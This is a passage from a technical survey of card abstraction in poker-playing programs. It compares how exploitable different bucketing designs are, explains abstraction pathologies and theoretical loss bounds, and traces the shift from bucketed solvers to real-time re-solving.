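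| | OCHS, OCHS | EMD, PCT | OCHS, PCT | PCT, OCHS | PCT, PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD, OCHS | 2.8 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 18.9 |
| OCHS, OCHS | | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| EMD, PCT | | | 2.6 | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| OCHS, PCT | | | | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| PCT, OCHS | | | | | 5.5 |

Circular results are possible in principle, but none appeared here. Matches can therefore serve as a check on the two exploitability columns.

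The CFR column fails this check. The two designs that combine earth mover's distance with OCHS have almost the same CFR exploitability, 282.9 and 282.4 mbb/g, but the one with imperfect recall won their match by 24.8 mbb/g. Across all twelve strategies, the rank correlation between average winnings and low CFR exploitability is −0.01, so neither ranking helps predict the other. For CFR-BR exploitability, the correlation is 0.85, and both rankings have the same top three designs in the same order.

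Exploitability and match results agree less further down the rankings. Under CFR-BR, the perfect-recall design with earth mover's distance and OCHS is exploitable for 84.0 mbb/g, less than three imperfect-recall designs that beat it in matches. CFR-BR measures how good a strategy the buckets allow, but the matches used the CFR strategies, whose exploitability it does not measure.

The best design has an exploitability of 64.8 mbb/g under CFR-BR and 282.4 mbb/g under ordinary CFR. Bucketing the opponent's hands accounts for the difference of 217.6 mbb/g, or 77% of the exploitability under ordinary CFR.

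Johanson later corrected one part of the comparison after Marcin Dukaczewski pointed out that only 1,950 different values of hand strength are possible on the river. The three imperfect-recall designs with percentile river buckets had therefore left 7,050 of their 9,000 river buckets empty. Johanson used the wasted memory to give the flop and turn about 66,000 buckets each. CFR-BR exploitability fell from 94.8 to 85.7 mbb/g for percentile buckets, from 80.6 to 75.3 for earth mover's distance, and from 88.5 to 80.4 for OCHS. With this correction, imperfect recall is less exploitable than perfect recall in all six combinations, and the design that scored 64.8 is still the best.

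### What a larger game buys

The 2012 paper and Bard and colleagues together give CFR-BR results for five sizes of limit hold'em with perfect recall:

| Split per round | Information sets | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96,056 | 218.5 |
| 3 | 476,934 | 175.8 |
| 5 | 3,624,290 | 122.4 |
| 8 | 23,551,424 | 101.3 |
| 12 | 118,671,936 | 87.3 |

The two smallest strategies would each fit on a floppy disk, and both are less exploitable than five of the seven competition programs from 2010.

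Making the game larger lowers exploitability, but with diminishing returns. Going from two-way to five-way splits makes the game 38 times larger and lowers exploitability by 44%. Going from five-way to twelve-way splits makes it 33 times larger and lowers exploitability by only 29%. At the later rate, a game would have to grow about 1,300-fold to halve its exploitability. Size matters even less when both players have buckets. In Bard and colleagues' tests, the same growth from five-way to twelve-way splits lowered the exploitability of ordinary CFR strategies by only 9%.

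Better buckets can reduce exploitability as much as a much larger abstract game can. Johanson reports an exploitability of 62.8 mbb/g for an imperfect-recall design with 18,630 buckets on each round after the first, built with earth mover's distance and OCHS. It has almost exactly as many information sets as the twelve-way split but is 28% less exploitable. Increasing the number of buckets to 34,470 lowered exploitability to 56.8 mbb/g. Keeping every flop hand separate and using 3,700 buckets on the turn and river gave the same 62.8 mbb/g as the 18,630-bucket design, at equal size.

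Hyperborean's 2011 abstraction, one of the largest bucketed games, had 5.8 billion information sets, about a hundred times as many as the games in the 2013 comparison. It merged only equivalent hands before the turn, then used 1.5 million turn buckets and 840,000 river buckets. The original CFR strategy was exploitable for 104.4 mbb/g. CFR-BR lowered this to 41.2 in the 2012 paper and to 37.2 after a longer run.

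Johanson's team then tried to reach 1 mbb/g, the level at which they would consider the game solved. They kept the first three rounds lossless and divided the river into just over two million buckets. The run used about two terabytes of memory and 1,024 processor cores, and ended with exploitability still at 26.6 mbb/g. Johanson thought more time might have lowered it to about 25. The team concluded that their buckets could not reach the target at that size. Cepheus, which solved the game three years later, used no lossy buckets.

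### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em has too many betting sequences to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a test that takes less computation. LBR plays real hands against a program and needs access to the program's strategy, but not to its buckets.

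LBR keeps a probability for each hand the opponent may hold. After each opposing action, it multiplies every hand's probability by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the total to 1. This gives the opponent's exact range. To choose its own action, LBR assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. If the pot is P and a call costs c, the values of calling and of raising by a are:

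call: w·P − (1 − w)·c

raise: f·P + (1 − f)·[ w′·(P + a) − (1 − w′)·(c + a) ]

Here w is the chance of winning against the whole range, f is the chance that the opponent folds to the raise, and w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 40 chips. If the opponent would fold to a 100-chip bet 60% of the time, and LBR would have a 20% chance of winning when called, betting is worth 60 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44 chips, so LBR bets.

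LBR plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a best response, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The bound can be far too low because LBR looks only one action ahead. For example, with the competition's stacks of 200 big blinds, a player who always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds per hand. A best response waits for the river and then goes all in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. When LBR could bet from the start, it went all in as soon as it was ahead and won only 34 big blinds per hand. It won 49 when the researchers made it check or call until the turn.

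### Losses of the no-limit programs

Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and the second- and third-placed programs of the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. They also tested a program that used no card buckets, allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets, and played with stacks of 100 big blinds. The table shows how much LBR won, in mbb/g, depending on which actions it could use. "Own bets" are the sizes in the program's abstract game, and "56 bets" are sizes from a twentieth of the pot to all in. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

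| LBR's actions | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot and all in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Own bets | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
| 56 bets | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bets | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

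Each of the four bucketed programs could lose more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/g of each other. Slumbot beat Act1 in those matches, although LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because its designers had used purification to save disk space.

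These losses are much larger than those in limit hold'em, partly because a player can lose up to 200 big blinds in a hand of the competition's no-limit game, compared with at most 24 in a hand of limit.

The table also shows that the bound is loose. LBR's winnings against Slumbot fell from 4,020 to 3,763 mbb/g when it could use more bet sizes. A true best response could never win less with extra sizes, because it can ignore any it doesn't need.

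### Card buckets or bet sizes?

A no-limit program can lose because it groups cards or because its abstract game contains only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets any other amount, the program has to treat it as one of those sizes, which is called translation.

LBR can separate the two causes by using only bets in the program's abstract game, which need no translation. Recent programs had nearly converged within their abstract games, so Lisý and Bowling attribute the remaining loss to the card buckets. With only these bets, LBR beat the two Hyperborean programs by 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/g. Adding bets from outside the abstract game raised the first figure by 7% and didn't raise the second. Part of the loss may come from solving against a bucketed opponent, as in limit hold'em, and LBR can't separate that part from the loss due to the limits of the buckets themselves.

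The program without card buckets had the opposite problem. An exact best response limited to the program's own bet sizes could win only 90 mbb/g, but LBR won 2,403 mbb/g once it could bet other amounts. LBR still won 1,849 mbb/g when its only options were to fold, call, go all in, bet the minimum, or bet two, four or eight times the pot.

Translating a bet randomly to one of the nearest known sizes, instead of always to the same one, lowered the loss only to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g in the test with all 56 bets.

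A no-limit program without card buckets can therefore still be easy to exploit if it saves memory by allowing very few bet sizes. The figures for the two kinds of program don't show exactly how much exploitability comes from each restriction, because the stacks and bet sizes differ and every figure is only a lower bound. But they show that either restriction alone can make a program exploitable for thousands of mbb/g.

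Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, report that a neural network that chooses bet sizes freely plays full no-limit hold'em about as well as a recent version of Slumbot. This result doesn't show how exploitable either program is. Recent exact measurements of how card buckets affect exploitability come from smaller games, such as Numeral211 hold'em and the river endgames described earlier. Definitions of exploitability also vary. Kubíček and colleagues add the two players' possible gains instead of averaging them, so their formula gives twice the value of the one used for limit hold'em.

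## When finer buckets help and when they hurt

Designers normally use extra memory to split buckets. This can make the solution easier to exploit, even though the finer game is closer to real poker. In Leduc hold'em, for example, letting both players tell jacks from queens can raise the first player's exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9 millibets per hand. Waugh and colleagues reported this in 2009 and called such cases abstraction pathologies.

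### Why refinement looks safe

A refinement only splits buckets, so a player can still play every old strategy by copying each old bucket's probabilities into its parts. In a decision problem with no opponent, the extra strategies could not hurt.

The poker competitions seemed to confirm this. According to Waugh and colleagues, the program that solved the largest abstract game had won more or less every year, and those games had grown to as many as 10¹² states. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) still describes the usual practice as solving the largest abstraction possible, but notes that even a strictly finer abstraction may not reduce exploitability.

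The argument is flawed because a solver looks for two strategies that are in equilibrium with each other, not for the least exploitable strategy available to a player. Splitting the buckets changes the imagined opponent as well as the player.

### Jacks, queens and kings

The Leduc experiments use four groupings of the private card. One keeps the three ranks separate (J, Q, K), two merge a pair of ranks (JQ, K and J, QK), and one merges all three (JQK). In the second round, the only information each grouping adds is whether the private card pairs the public card. Even the J, Q, K grouping is lossy, because a player with an unpaired king can't tell whether the public card is a jack or a queen. If both players use the same grouping, the 288 information sets shrink to 198 for J, Q, K, to 132 for either two-way grouping, and to 66 for JQK.

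Waugh and colleagues solved the abstract games by linear programming and calculated what an unrestricted opponent could win against the first player's strategy. Each cell below gives the exploitability, in millibets per hand, of the equilibrium their solver found, then that of the least exploitable equilibrium of the same abstract game. A dash means the paper gives no figure. When the opponent has no buckets, all equilibria are equally exploitable, so one figure is enough.

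| First player's buckets | Opponent: none | Opponent: J, Q, K | Opponent: JQ, K | Opponent: J, QK | Opponent: JQK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 491.0 / 482.7 | 348.9 / 290.3 | 345.7 / 232.9 | 459.5 / 328.8 |
| J, Q, K | 55.2 | 359.9 / 357.7 | 401.3 / 340.3 | – | – |
| JQ, K | 69.0 | 274.1 / 273.8 | 272.2 / 272.2 | – | – |
| J, QK | 126.3 | – | – | 440.6 / 440.6 | – |
| JQK | 219.3 | – | – | – | 755.8 / 710.1 |

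(One of the paper's tables prints 272.1 and 440.0 for two of the equilibria found, which would make them less exploitable than the best ones. Its other table has 272.2 and 440.6.)

Some refinements greatly reduce exploitability. When both players put all three ranks in one bucket, the first player is exploitable for 755.8 millibets per hand, whereas a player who checks and folds to every bet loses at most the one-chip ante, or 500 millibets. If both players can tell a king from the other ranks (JQ, K), the figure falls to 272.2. If they can tell a jack from the other ranks instead (J, QK), it falls to 440.6. Separating all three ranks refines both groupings, but its figure of 359.9 is better than that of J, QK and worse than that of JQ, K.

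The pattern is clearer when only the first player's buckets change. Against an opponent whose buckets are J, Q, K, the first player's exploitability rises from 274.1 with JQ, K to 359.9 with J, Q, K and 491.0 with no buckets. Against an opponent without buckets, more information always lowers the first player's exploitability, from 219.3 down to zero.

Refining only the opponent's buckets is just as erratic. If the first player's hands are not bucketed, exploitability falls from 459.5 to 348.9 when the opponent can tell kings from other cards, then rises to 491.0 when the opponent can distinguish all three ranks. It reaches zero only when the opponent has no restrictions left.

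The paper finds the same kind of reversal with bet sizes. In no-limit Leduc, a first player whose abstract game allows only all-in bets is exploitable for 238.0 millibets per hand. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raises that player's exploitability to 373.3.

### Is it just an unlucky equilibrium?

An abstract game can have many equilibria. They all earn the same in that game but can perform very differently in the real one, because an opponent limited to the buckets may be unable to exploit a mistake that a real opponent would. A solver returns whichever equilibrium it reaches, so the finer game might contain a good solution that the solver missed.

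To test this, Waugh and colleagues wrote a second linear program. It finds the strategy, among those optimal in the abstract game, that limits an opponent playing the real game to the smallest winnings. The program must represent all of the opponent's strategies in the real game, so it is practical only for small games.

Part of the damage comes from which equilibrium the solver happens to find. When the first player's cards were not bucketed and the opponent's were grouped as J, QK, the solver's equilibrium was exploitable for 345.7 millibets per hand, while the best one would have been exploitable for 232.9. But when both players use J, Q, K, choosing the best equilibrium lowers exploitability only from 359.9 to 357.7, still far above the 272.2 that the solver happened to reach with the coarser JQ, K.

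Even with the best choice of equilibrium, a well-informed player can be more exploitable than one who knows almost nothing about the cards. An unbucketed first player whose strategy is computed against a bucketed opponent is exploitable for at least 232.9, whichever bucketed opponent is used. A first player with JQK knows nothing about the private card until the public card appears, and then learns only whether the two match. When that player's strategy is computed against an unbucketed opponent, it is exploitable for 219.3.

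The researchers did not look for the worst equilibrium of each game, because they considered that search intractable even for small games. The solver's figures therefore don't show how bad a solution could be in the worst case.

### Two rows and four columns

Waugh and colleagues explain the mechanism with a much smaller game. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, at the same time, and the table gives what the row player wins from the column player:

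| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability of playing B. The row player then wins 7 on average against a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. A safe strategy makes the lowest of these four numbers as high as possible. This happens where c and d pay the same:

8 − 3p = 6p, so p = 8/9, and the guaranteed win is 48/9 ≈ 5.33

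Suppose the abstract game contains only columns a and b. The row player can then win 7 with any p from 5/8 to 1. This range includes 8/9, the optimal value in the real game, so the solver may choose it. At worst it picks 5/8, which guarantees 3.75 in the real game.

Adding column c makes the abstract game more realistic. The solver now balances b against c:

2 + 8p = 8 − 3p, so p = 6/11

| Columns in the solved game | P(B) | Value in the solved game | Guaranteed in the real game |
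|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The refined game has only one solution, and it is worse than every solution of the coarser game. A earns 8 against column c and B earns only 5, so adding c makes A more attractive. A is dangerous because it earns nothing against column d. The opponent in the solved game doesn't have column d, so the solver learns to exploit an opponent who can't respond properly.

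Giving the row player more options can do even greater damage. If the solved game contains only row B and column c, the row player must play B, which guarantees 5 in the real game. If A is added while the opponent still has only c, the solver switches to A because it wins 8 instead of 5. In the real game, the opponent answers with d, and the row player wins nothing.

Buckets remove columns in much the same way. Each column is a complete plan of play for the opponent, and an opponent who must treat jacks and queens alike has no plan that bets queens and checks jacks. Splitting a bucket restores some of the missing plans. The solver adjusts its strategy to those, which can make the strategy more vulnerable to the plans still missing.

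### The one safe case

Waugh and colleagues proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that refining a player's buckets can't hurt if the opponent has no buckets. For the proof, let g(σ) be the guarantee of a strategy σ, meaning the least it wins on average against any opponent in the real game. If the real game's value to the player is v, the exploitability of σ is v − g(σ).

1. In an equilibrium against an unbucketed opponent, the player's strategy has the highest guarantee that the player's buckets allow. This follows from the minimax theorem, which holds for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.
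2. Every strategy that the old buckets allow remains available after a split.
3. The best guarantee after the split is therefore at least as high as the best one before it.
4. The value v belongs to the real game and stays the same, so exploitability stays the same or falls.

Step 1 of the proof fails when the opponent is bucketed. The solver then maximises what σ wins against opponents in the abstract game, which can be much more than g(σ). In the matrix game, adding row A raised the value of the solved game from 5 to 8 but lowered the real guarantee from 5 to 0.

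The first column of the Leduc results follows the theorem, but the theorem applies only when one abstraction refines the other. The JQ, K abstraction and the J, QK abstraction both have two preflop buckets, and neither refines the other, so the theorem can't predict that one will be exploitable for 69.0 millibets per hand and the other for 126.3. It also doesn't help a designer choose between two ways of forming 9,000 buckets.

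The safe case, where one player is unbucketed, is also rarely practical, because the solver normally has to store that player's entire side of the real game. Waugh and colleagues point out that this is feasible only if the two players have very different numbers of choices, which isn't true in poker. CFR-BR avoids this storage by recomputing the unbucketed opponent's response each time it is needed.

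### Rare or common?

Waugh and colleagues expected pathologies to be common in larger poker games, because they had found them using ordinary poker abstractions that weren't designed to fail. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* calls such pathologies rare. Neither paper measures how often they occur in full hold'em.

Results in larger games mostly improve with more buckets. Average exploitability fell steadily as the number of buckets rose from 20 to 50 and beyond, both in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* and in the turn endgames of *Abstraction Agent*. But k-means builds each set of buckets from scratch, so the 50 buckets are not necessarily subdivisions of the 20. The averages could also hide individual boards where exploitability rose with more buckets.

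The experiments on Numeral211 hold'em are a better test, because FROI strictly refines PAOI by including a hand's history, which PAOI ignores. Strategies computed with FROI were much less exploitable, even when both players used the same grouping. But FROI has thirteen times as many third-round classes as PAOI, and that much extra information may outweigh the harm from exploiting a bucketed opponent.

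The same harm appeared in Bard and colleagues' tests on limit hold'em. Giving finer buckets to the program alone raised its exploitability, while giving them to both players lowered it. The twelve-way split isn't a strict refinement of the five-way split, because the two divide the hands at different points, but the increase has the same cause as the Leduc reversals. Refining both sides seems to work on average because modeling a stronger opponent offsets much of the program's tendency to exploit a weak one.

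### Putting a ceiling on the loss

A designer might settle for a guaranteed limit on how much an abstraction can lose. Early guarantees of this kind covered special cases, such as games about patrolling guards. In 2014, Kroer and Sandholm proved bounds for a broad class of perfect-recall abstractions. Their *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2016, revised in 2018) extended these bounds to abstractions in which players forget some of what they knew.

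To compare two merged information sets, their method pairs each possible ending that can follow from one with an ending that can follow from the other. Paired endings must have the same actions by the player from that point on, and the opponent must have passed through the same information sets of the abstract game and acted identically there. Three kinds of error can remain:

- The payoff error R is the difference between the payoffs of paired endings. A designer may first multiply one set of payoffs by a constant, because doubling every payoff doesn't change which action is best.
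- The transition error T is the difference in the probabilities of later chance events, multiplied by the largest payoff at stake. For example, one draw might improve on 9 of 46 river cards and another on 8.
- The distribution error D is the difference in how likely the player is to be in each possible state within the information set, again multiplied by the largest payoff. In poker, this covers differences in the opponent's possible hands that come from the deal.

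If the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the abstract game, the most that a player could gain by switching strategies in the real game is at most

ε = max over plans Σ_I P(I) · max_J [ 2(R + T) + D ]

The sum covers every information set I, at every level of the game, that the player can reach with a given plan. P(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent lead to I, and J runs over the information sets merged with I. R and T are averages over the states in I. The sum counts R and T twice because an error can make one action look better than it is and another look worse. If the solver stops early, each term also includes the regret that remains.

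### What the ceiling can miss

The earlier merge of two hands with equities of 0.30 and 0.50, facing a pot-sized bet, shows how loose this can be. Suppose the better hand beats everything the weaker one beats, plus another 20% of opposing hands. Calling wins two pots or loses one, so the payoffs differ by three pots in 20% of cases:

R = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 pot, T = 0, D = 0, so ε = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 pots

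The actual loss was 0.05 pot. Under the same assumption, the ceiling is also 1.2 pots for the hands with equities of 0.40 and 0.60, even though they can share a bucket without any loss. The formula gives the same ceiling whether or not sharing a bucket changes a decision.

Weighting by probability is still a large improvement over earlier work. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* used the largest payoff error at any ending of the game. Kroer and Sandholm explain that by this measure, a pair of aces is as far from a pair of kings as from a pair of twos, because in both cases at least one opposing hand changes the winner. Averaging over the opposing hands puts aces much closer to kings than to twos.

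The bounds also differ in how errors accumulate:

| Result | Players may forget | Payoff part grows with | Solutions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No-Regret Learning*, 2012 | Yes | Number of information sets | Those from CFR |
| Kroer and Sandholm, 2014 | No | Does not grow with depth | Exact equilibria |
| Kroer and Sandholm, 2016 | Yes | Number of levels where the player acts | Exact equilibria and low-regret strategies |

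The number of information sets can grow exponentially with the number of levels, because each additional level can multiply it. Including low-regret strategies matters because finding an equilibrium can be computationally intractable when players forget. Under the 2016 result, CFR only has to make regret small at each information set, rather than find an equilibrium, and it can do this in the class of games the theorem covers.

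### Finding the best buckets is hard

Finding the abstraction that minimises the bound is computationally hard. Kroer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any abstraction with a limited number of information sets keeps the bound below a given value, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. The result holds even with a single player and a game tree of height two.

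The proof turns a standard clustering problem into a game. Each point on a plane becomes an information set with two possible states, and the point's coordinates become the payoffs of one action in those states. Dividing the points into compact clusters is then the same problem as merging the information sets with a small payoff error.

Clustering also provides a partial solution. If all merges are on one level, satisfy the pairing conditions and use payoffs on the same scale, the error obeys the triangle inequality. When the players' own choices determine which information set they reach, the aim is to minimise the largest error in any bucket. A known clustering algorithm quickly finds a grouping whose largest error is at most twice the minimum. When chance determines the information set, as with cards, the aim is to minimise a weighted sum of each information set's largest error within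 its bucket. Kroer and Sandholm knew of no earlier work on that problem.

Rescaling the payoffs breaks the triangle inequality. For example, three information sets might have payoffs of (1, 2), (5, 11) and (10, 23). Multiplying the first by 5 gives (5, 10), which differs from the second by 1. Multiplying the second by 2 gives (10, 22), which differs from the third by 1. But multiplying the first by 10 gives (10, 20), which differs from the third by 3, more than the other two differences combined.

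Most games need abstraction on several levels, and merges on one level affect which merges are valid on another. Applying the method one level at a time therefore doesn't preserve the factor of two.

### Poker with dice

Kroer and Sandholm tested their bounds on die-roll poker, mentioned earlier, in which only the total of a player's two private rolls counts at showdown. Each player antes one chip. Raises are two chips after the first roll and four after the second, and nobody can put in more than 13 chips.

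Two rolls of a six-sided die have 36 possible outcomes, and the researchers used integer programming to find the best way to merge these into clusters at the last level. With one or two clusters, the bound exceeded the largest possible payoff, so it guaranteed nothing. With eight clusters, it fell below what a player loses by always folding. With eleven, one for each possible total, it reached zero.

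Another experiment used four-sided dice and correlated the two players' rolls. A player's first and second rolls then contain information about the opponent's, so two hands with the same total are no longer equivalent. CFR still worked fairly well. At the strongest correlation, the two players' regrets in the full game added up to about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. The bounds ranged from about equal to the remaining regret to around 100 times that.

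The exact set-up of that experiment is unclear because the paper's formula makes some probabilities negative. It gives the probability of rolling v₁ and v₂ as 1/16 − c|v₁ − v₂|, which is negative for some rolls at every tested value of c from 0.03 up to the maximum of 0.07. The results show that CFR can work outside the lossless case, but they are weak evidence about how tight the bound is at a particular level of correlation.

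### When identical payoffs are not enough

The pairing conditions exclude most practical poker abstractions. Kroer and Sandholm state in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018) that the best heuristic methods don't satisfy the requirement that the opponent's information sets and actions match.

Without this requirement, merging information sets can cause large losses. One of their examples is a zero-sum game in which merging two of a player's information sets produces no payoff error. But the opponent, whose information sets aren't merged, can arrange play so that the player should go left in one and right in the other. A player who can't tell them apart loses half a unit per game, compared with possible payoffs of about one unit.

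The two unpaired kings from the earlier Leduc examples show how this happens in poker. Mapping the opponent's jacks in one case to queens in the other makes all the payoffs match, but the betting can still make a losing showdown much more likely in one case.

The 2018 framework drops the pairing requirement by comparing the games in two stages. It first compares the real game with a version of the abstract game in which players forget nothing, then compares that version with the abstract game. Adding the payoff and probability differences from both stages accounts exactly for the error due to abstraction. The framework is also the first to cover approximate equilibria, which is useful because solvers rarely find exact ones.

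This account requires knowing the strategy and a best response to it, and a researcher who has both can measure exploitability directly. To put an upper bound on exploitability before solving the game, Kroer and Sandholm have to bring back a weaker form of the old assumptions.

### Why a ceiling allows reversals

With the pairings fixed, splitting a bucket leaves fewer hands to compare and can't raise an upper bound on the loss that takes the worst case over all strategies. The bound reaches zero when only equivalent hands share a bucket. The actual loss can rise or fall as long as it doesn't exceed the bound. For example, the bound might fall from 1,000 to 800 millibets per hand while exploitability rises from 272.2 to 359.9, without violating either bound. Such increases must disappear as the bound approaches zero, but poker programs have usually used buckets far too coarse for that to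 help.

Designers of poker programs therefore had little reason to use these bounds. The first bounds for imperfect-recall abstractions appeared in 2012, when programs that forgot earlier buckets were already competing, and didn't cover the abstractions those programs used. The dice experiments also merged hands on only one level, and errors add up when a program merges hands on several. In limit hold'em, researchers had been able to measure exploitability directly since 2011, which was more informative than a loose upper bound.

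The FPIRA and CFR+IRA algorithms described earlier, from *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018), instead restore distinctions until the strategy is good enough in the real game. The designer can therefore limit the loss but not the size of the abstraction. Poker designers, by contrast, had a fixed amount of memory and needed the best strategy that would fit in it.

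## Why bucketed solvers led computer poker and what replaced them

From 2003 until about 2017, the strongest poker programs were solvers that grouped hands into buckets. Buckets made the game small enough to fit in memory. They also gave designers a simple way to turn a more efficient algorithm or a bigger computer into stronger play, because they could use more buckets. This approach lost its lead once programs could compute new strategies during play for only the part of the game they had reached.

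### Six or seven buckets per player

Shi and Littman's *Towards Approximately Optimal Poker* (2000) describes early experiments with a game that had 200 possible hands and one betting round. They ranked the hands by strength, grouped neighbouring hands into between 4 and 200 bins, and computed one player's strategy for each grouping. Over 100,000 games against the other player's optimal strategy, the strategy with 20 bins did almost as well as the one with 200. Strategies with a few bins also did well in a simplified hold'em with three cards in play, where they ranked unfinished hands by the average value of the hands they could become.

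These results were encouraging, but the opponent's strategy was fixed. An opponent who adapted to the bins might have won much more.

Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003), in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, applied the idea to limit hold'em. They combined several simplifications to shrink the game by a factor of about 100 billion. They allowed three bets per round instead of four, which reduced the ways a round could continue from nine to seven. They replaced the four-round game with overlapping models of up to three rounds, and gave each player six or seven buckets per round.

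Their abstract game replaced the cards with pairs of buckets, one bucket for each player, and a table of the probabilities that a new public card would turn one pair into another. With seven buckets per player, there are 49 pairs and 49 × 49 = 2,401 probabilities. The solver bluffed mostly with hands from the one bucket reserved for weak hands that could become very strong.

Linear programming could not handle much more than this. After the flop, one of the resulting programs, PsOpti1, ignored what the preflop betting revealed and assumed that both players could still hold any hand with equal probability. Yet Billings and colleagues report that their programs could beat strong human players, whereas any competent player had easily beaten the best earlier programs.

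### More memory, more buckets

CFR made much larger abstract games practical from 2007. The table shows how many buckets some of the programs in this history used. Figures of 169 and 1,286,792 mean that the program merged only equivalent hands.

| Year | Program | Game | Preflop | Flop | Turn | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | PsOpti1 | Limit | – | 6–7 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| 2007 | First CFR program | Limit | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
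| 2011 | Hyperborean | Limit | 169 | 1,286,792 | 1.5 million | 840,000 |
| 2014 | Tartanian7 | No-limit | 169 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Tartanian7 had fewer buckets than Hyperborean but a larger abstract game, because each extra bet size in no-limit hold'em multiplies the number of betting sequences, and a program must store every bucket for each sequence.

Waugh and colleagues observed that the program with the largest abstract game usually won the annual competition. Finer buckets can make a strategy more exploitable, but few opponents looked for such weaknesses.

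Matches against people were a harder test. Ganzfried recounts two sets of matches played by Polaris, a limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta. In 2007, it played four matches of 500 hands against professionals, winning one, losing two and tying one. An improved version played six professionals in 2008, winning three matches, losing two and tying one. In these duplicate matches, the same cards were played twice with the sides reversed to reduce the effect of luck, but a few matches of 500 hands are still weak evidence of a small advantage.

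### Claudico's match in 2015

The first such contest in no-limit hold'em took place in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. Tartanian7's successor, Claudico, played 20,000 hands against each of four leading specialists: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The humans won by 732,713 chips over the 80,000 hands, or 91.6 mbb/g. This margin was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

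For the first three rounds, Claudico looked up its actions in a bucketed strategy that had taken 961 processor cores several months to compute. On the river, it solved the rest of the hand afresh:

1. It used the stored strategy to work out how likely each player was to hold each hand after the betting so far.
2. It calculated each hand's equity against the opponent's range.
3. It put hands with similar equity into the same bucket.
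4. It solved the small game by linear programming, using the real size of the pot.

Polk told Ganzfried he thought this river play was the strongest part of the program. But the third step still caused a problem with large bluffs. In Ganzfried's example, the board is J♠T♠4♠K♣Q♥, and 3♣2♣ and 3♠2♣ are both as weak as a hand can be. The solver puts them in the same bucket, although holding the 3♠ reduces the opponent's possible flushes from 45 to 36.

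That difference matters most when the bet is much larger than the pot. In one hand, Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700, so the bluff loses money if the opponent calls more than 8.2% of the time. Suppose the opponent calls with every flush and folds 455 other hands, none of which contains a three or a deuce:

| Player's hand | Hands that call | Hands that fold | Average result of bluffing |
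|---|---|---|---|
| 3♣2♣ | 45 | 455 | −163 chips |
| 3♠2♣ | 36 | 455 | +182 chips |

Claudico's team removed the largest bets from the river solver partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets. The bucketing error was real, but nobody knows how much it cost Claudico.

Polk considered Claudico's handling of unfamiliar bet sizes its biggest weakness. In one hand, the program folded an ace and a four of the same suit before the flop after putting in about half its chips. It had treated the opponent's raise as a smaller one, so it acted as if it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000. More card buckets would not have fixed this error. Re-solving can fix it because it starts from the real pot, but Claudico re-solved only on the river.

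### A coarse plan first, a fine one later

A strategy for the whole game has to cover every board and every betting sequence, but by the river the players have reached one particular board through one particular betting sequence. In limit hold'em, only ten decision points remain, and the player to act can hold 1,081 different hands. That makes 10 × 1,081 = 10,810 information sets, compared with 3.2 × 10¹⁴ in the whole game, so a program can easily store them without buckets.

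A program that re-solves during play still needs a plan for the earlier rounds, often called a blueprint, which also supplies the starting ranges for re-solving. For example, if an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and the blueprint raises with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones, the program assumes after a raise that the opponent has a strong hand 80% of the time. Bucketing errors in the blueprint can therefore affect the new solution even if the re-solver uses no buckets. The blueprint raises equally often with two hands from the same bucket, even if a good player would raise with only one of them, and the re-solver starts from those frequencies.

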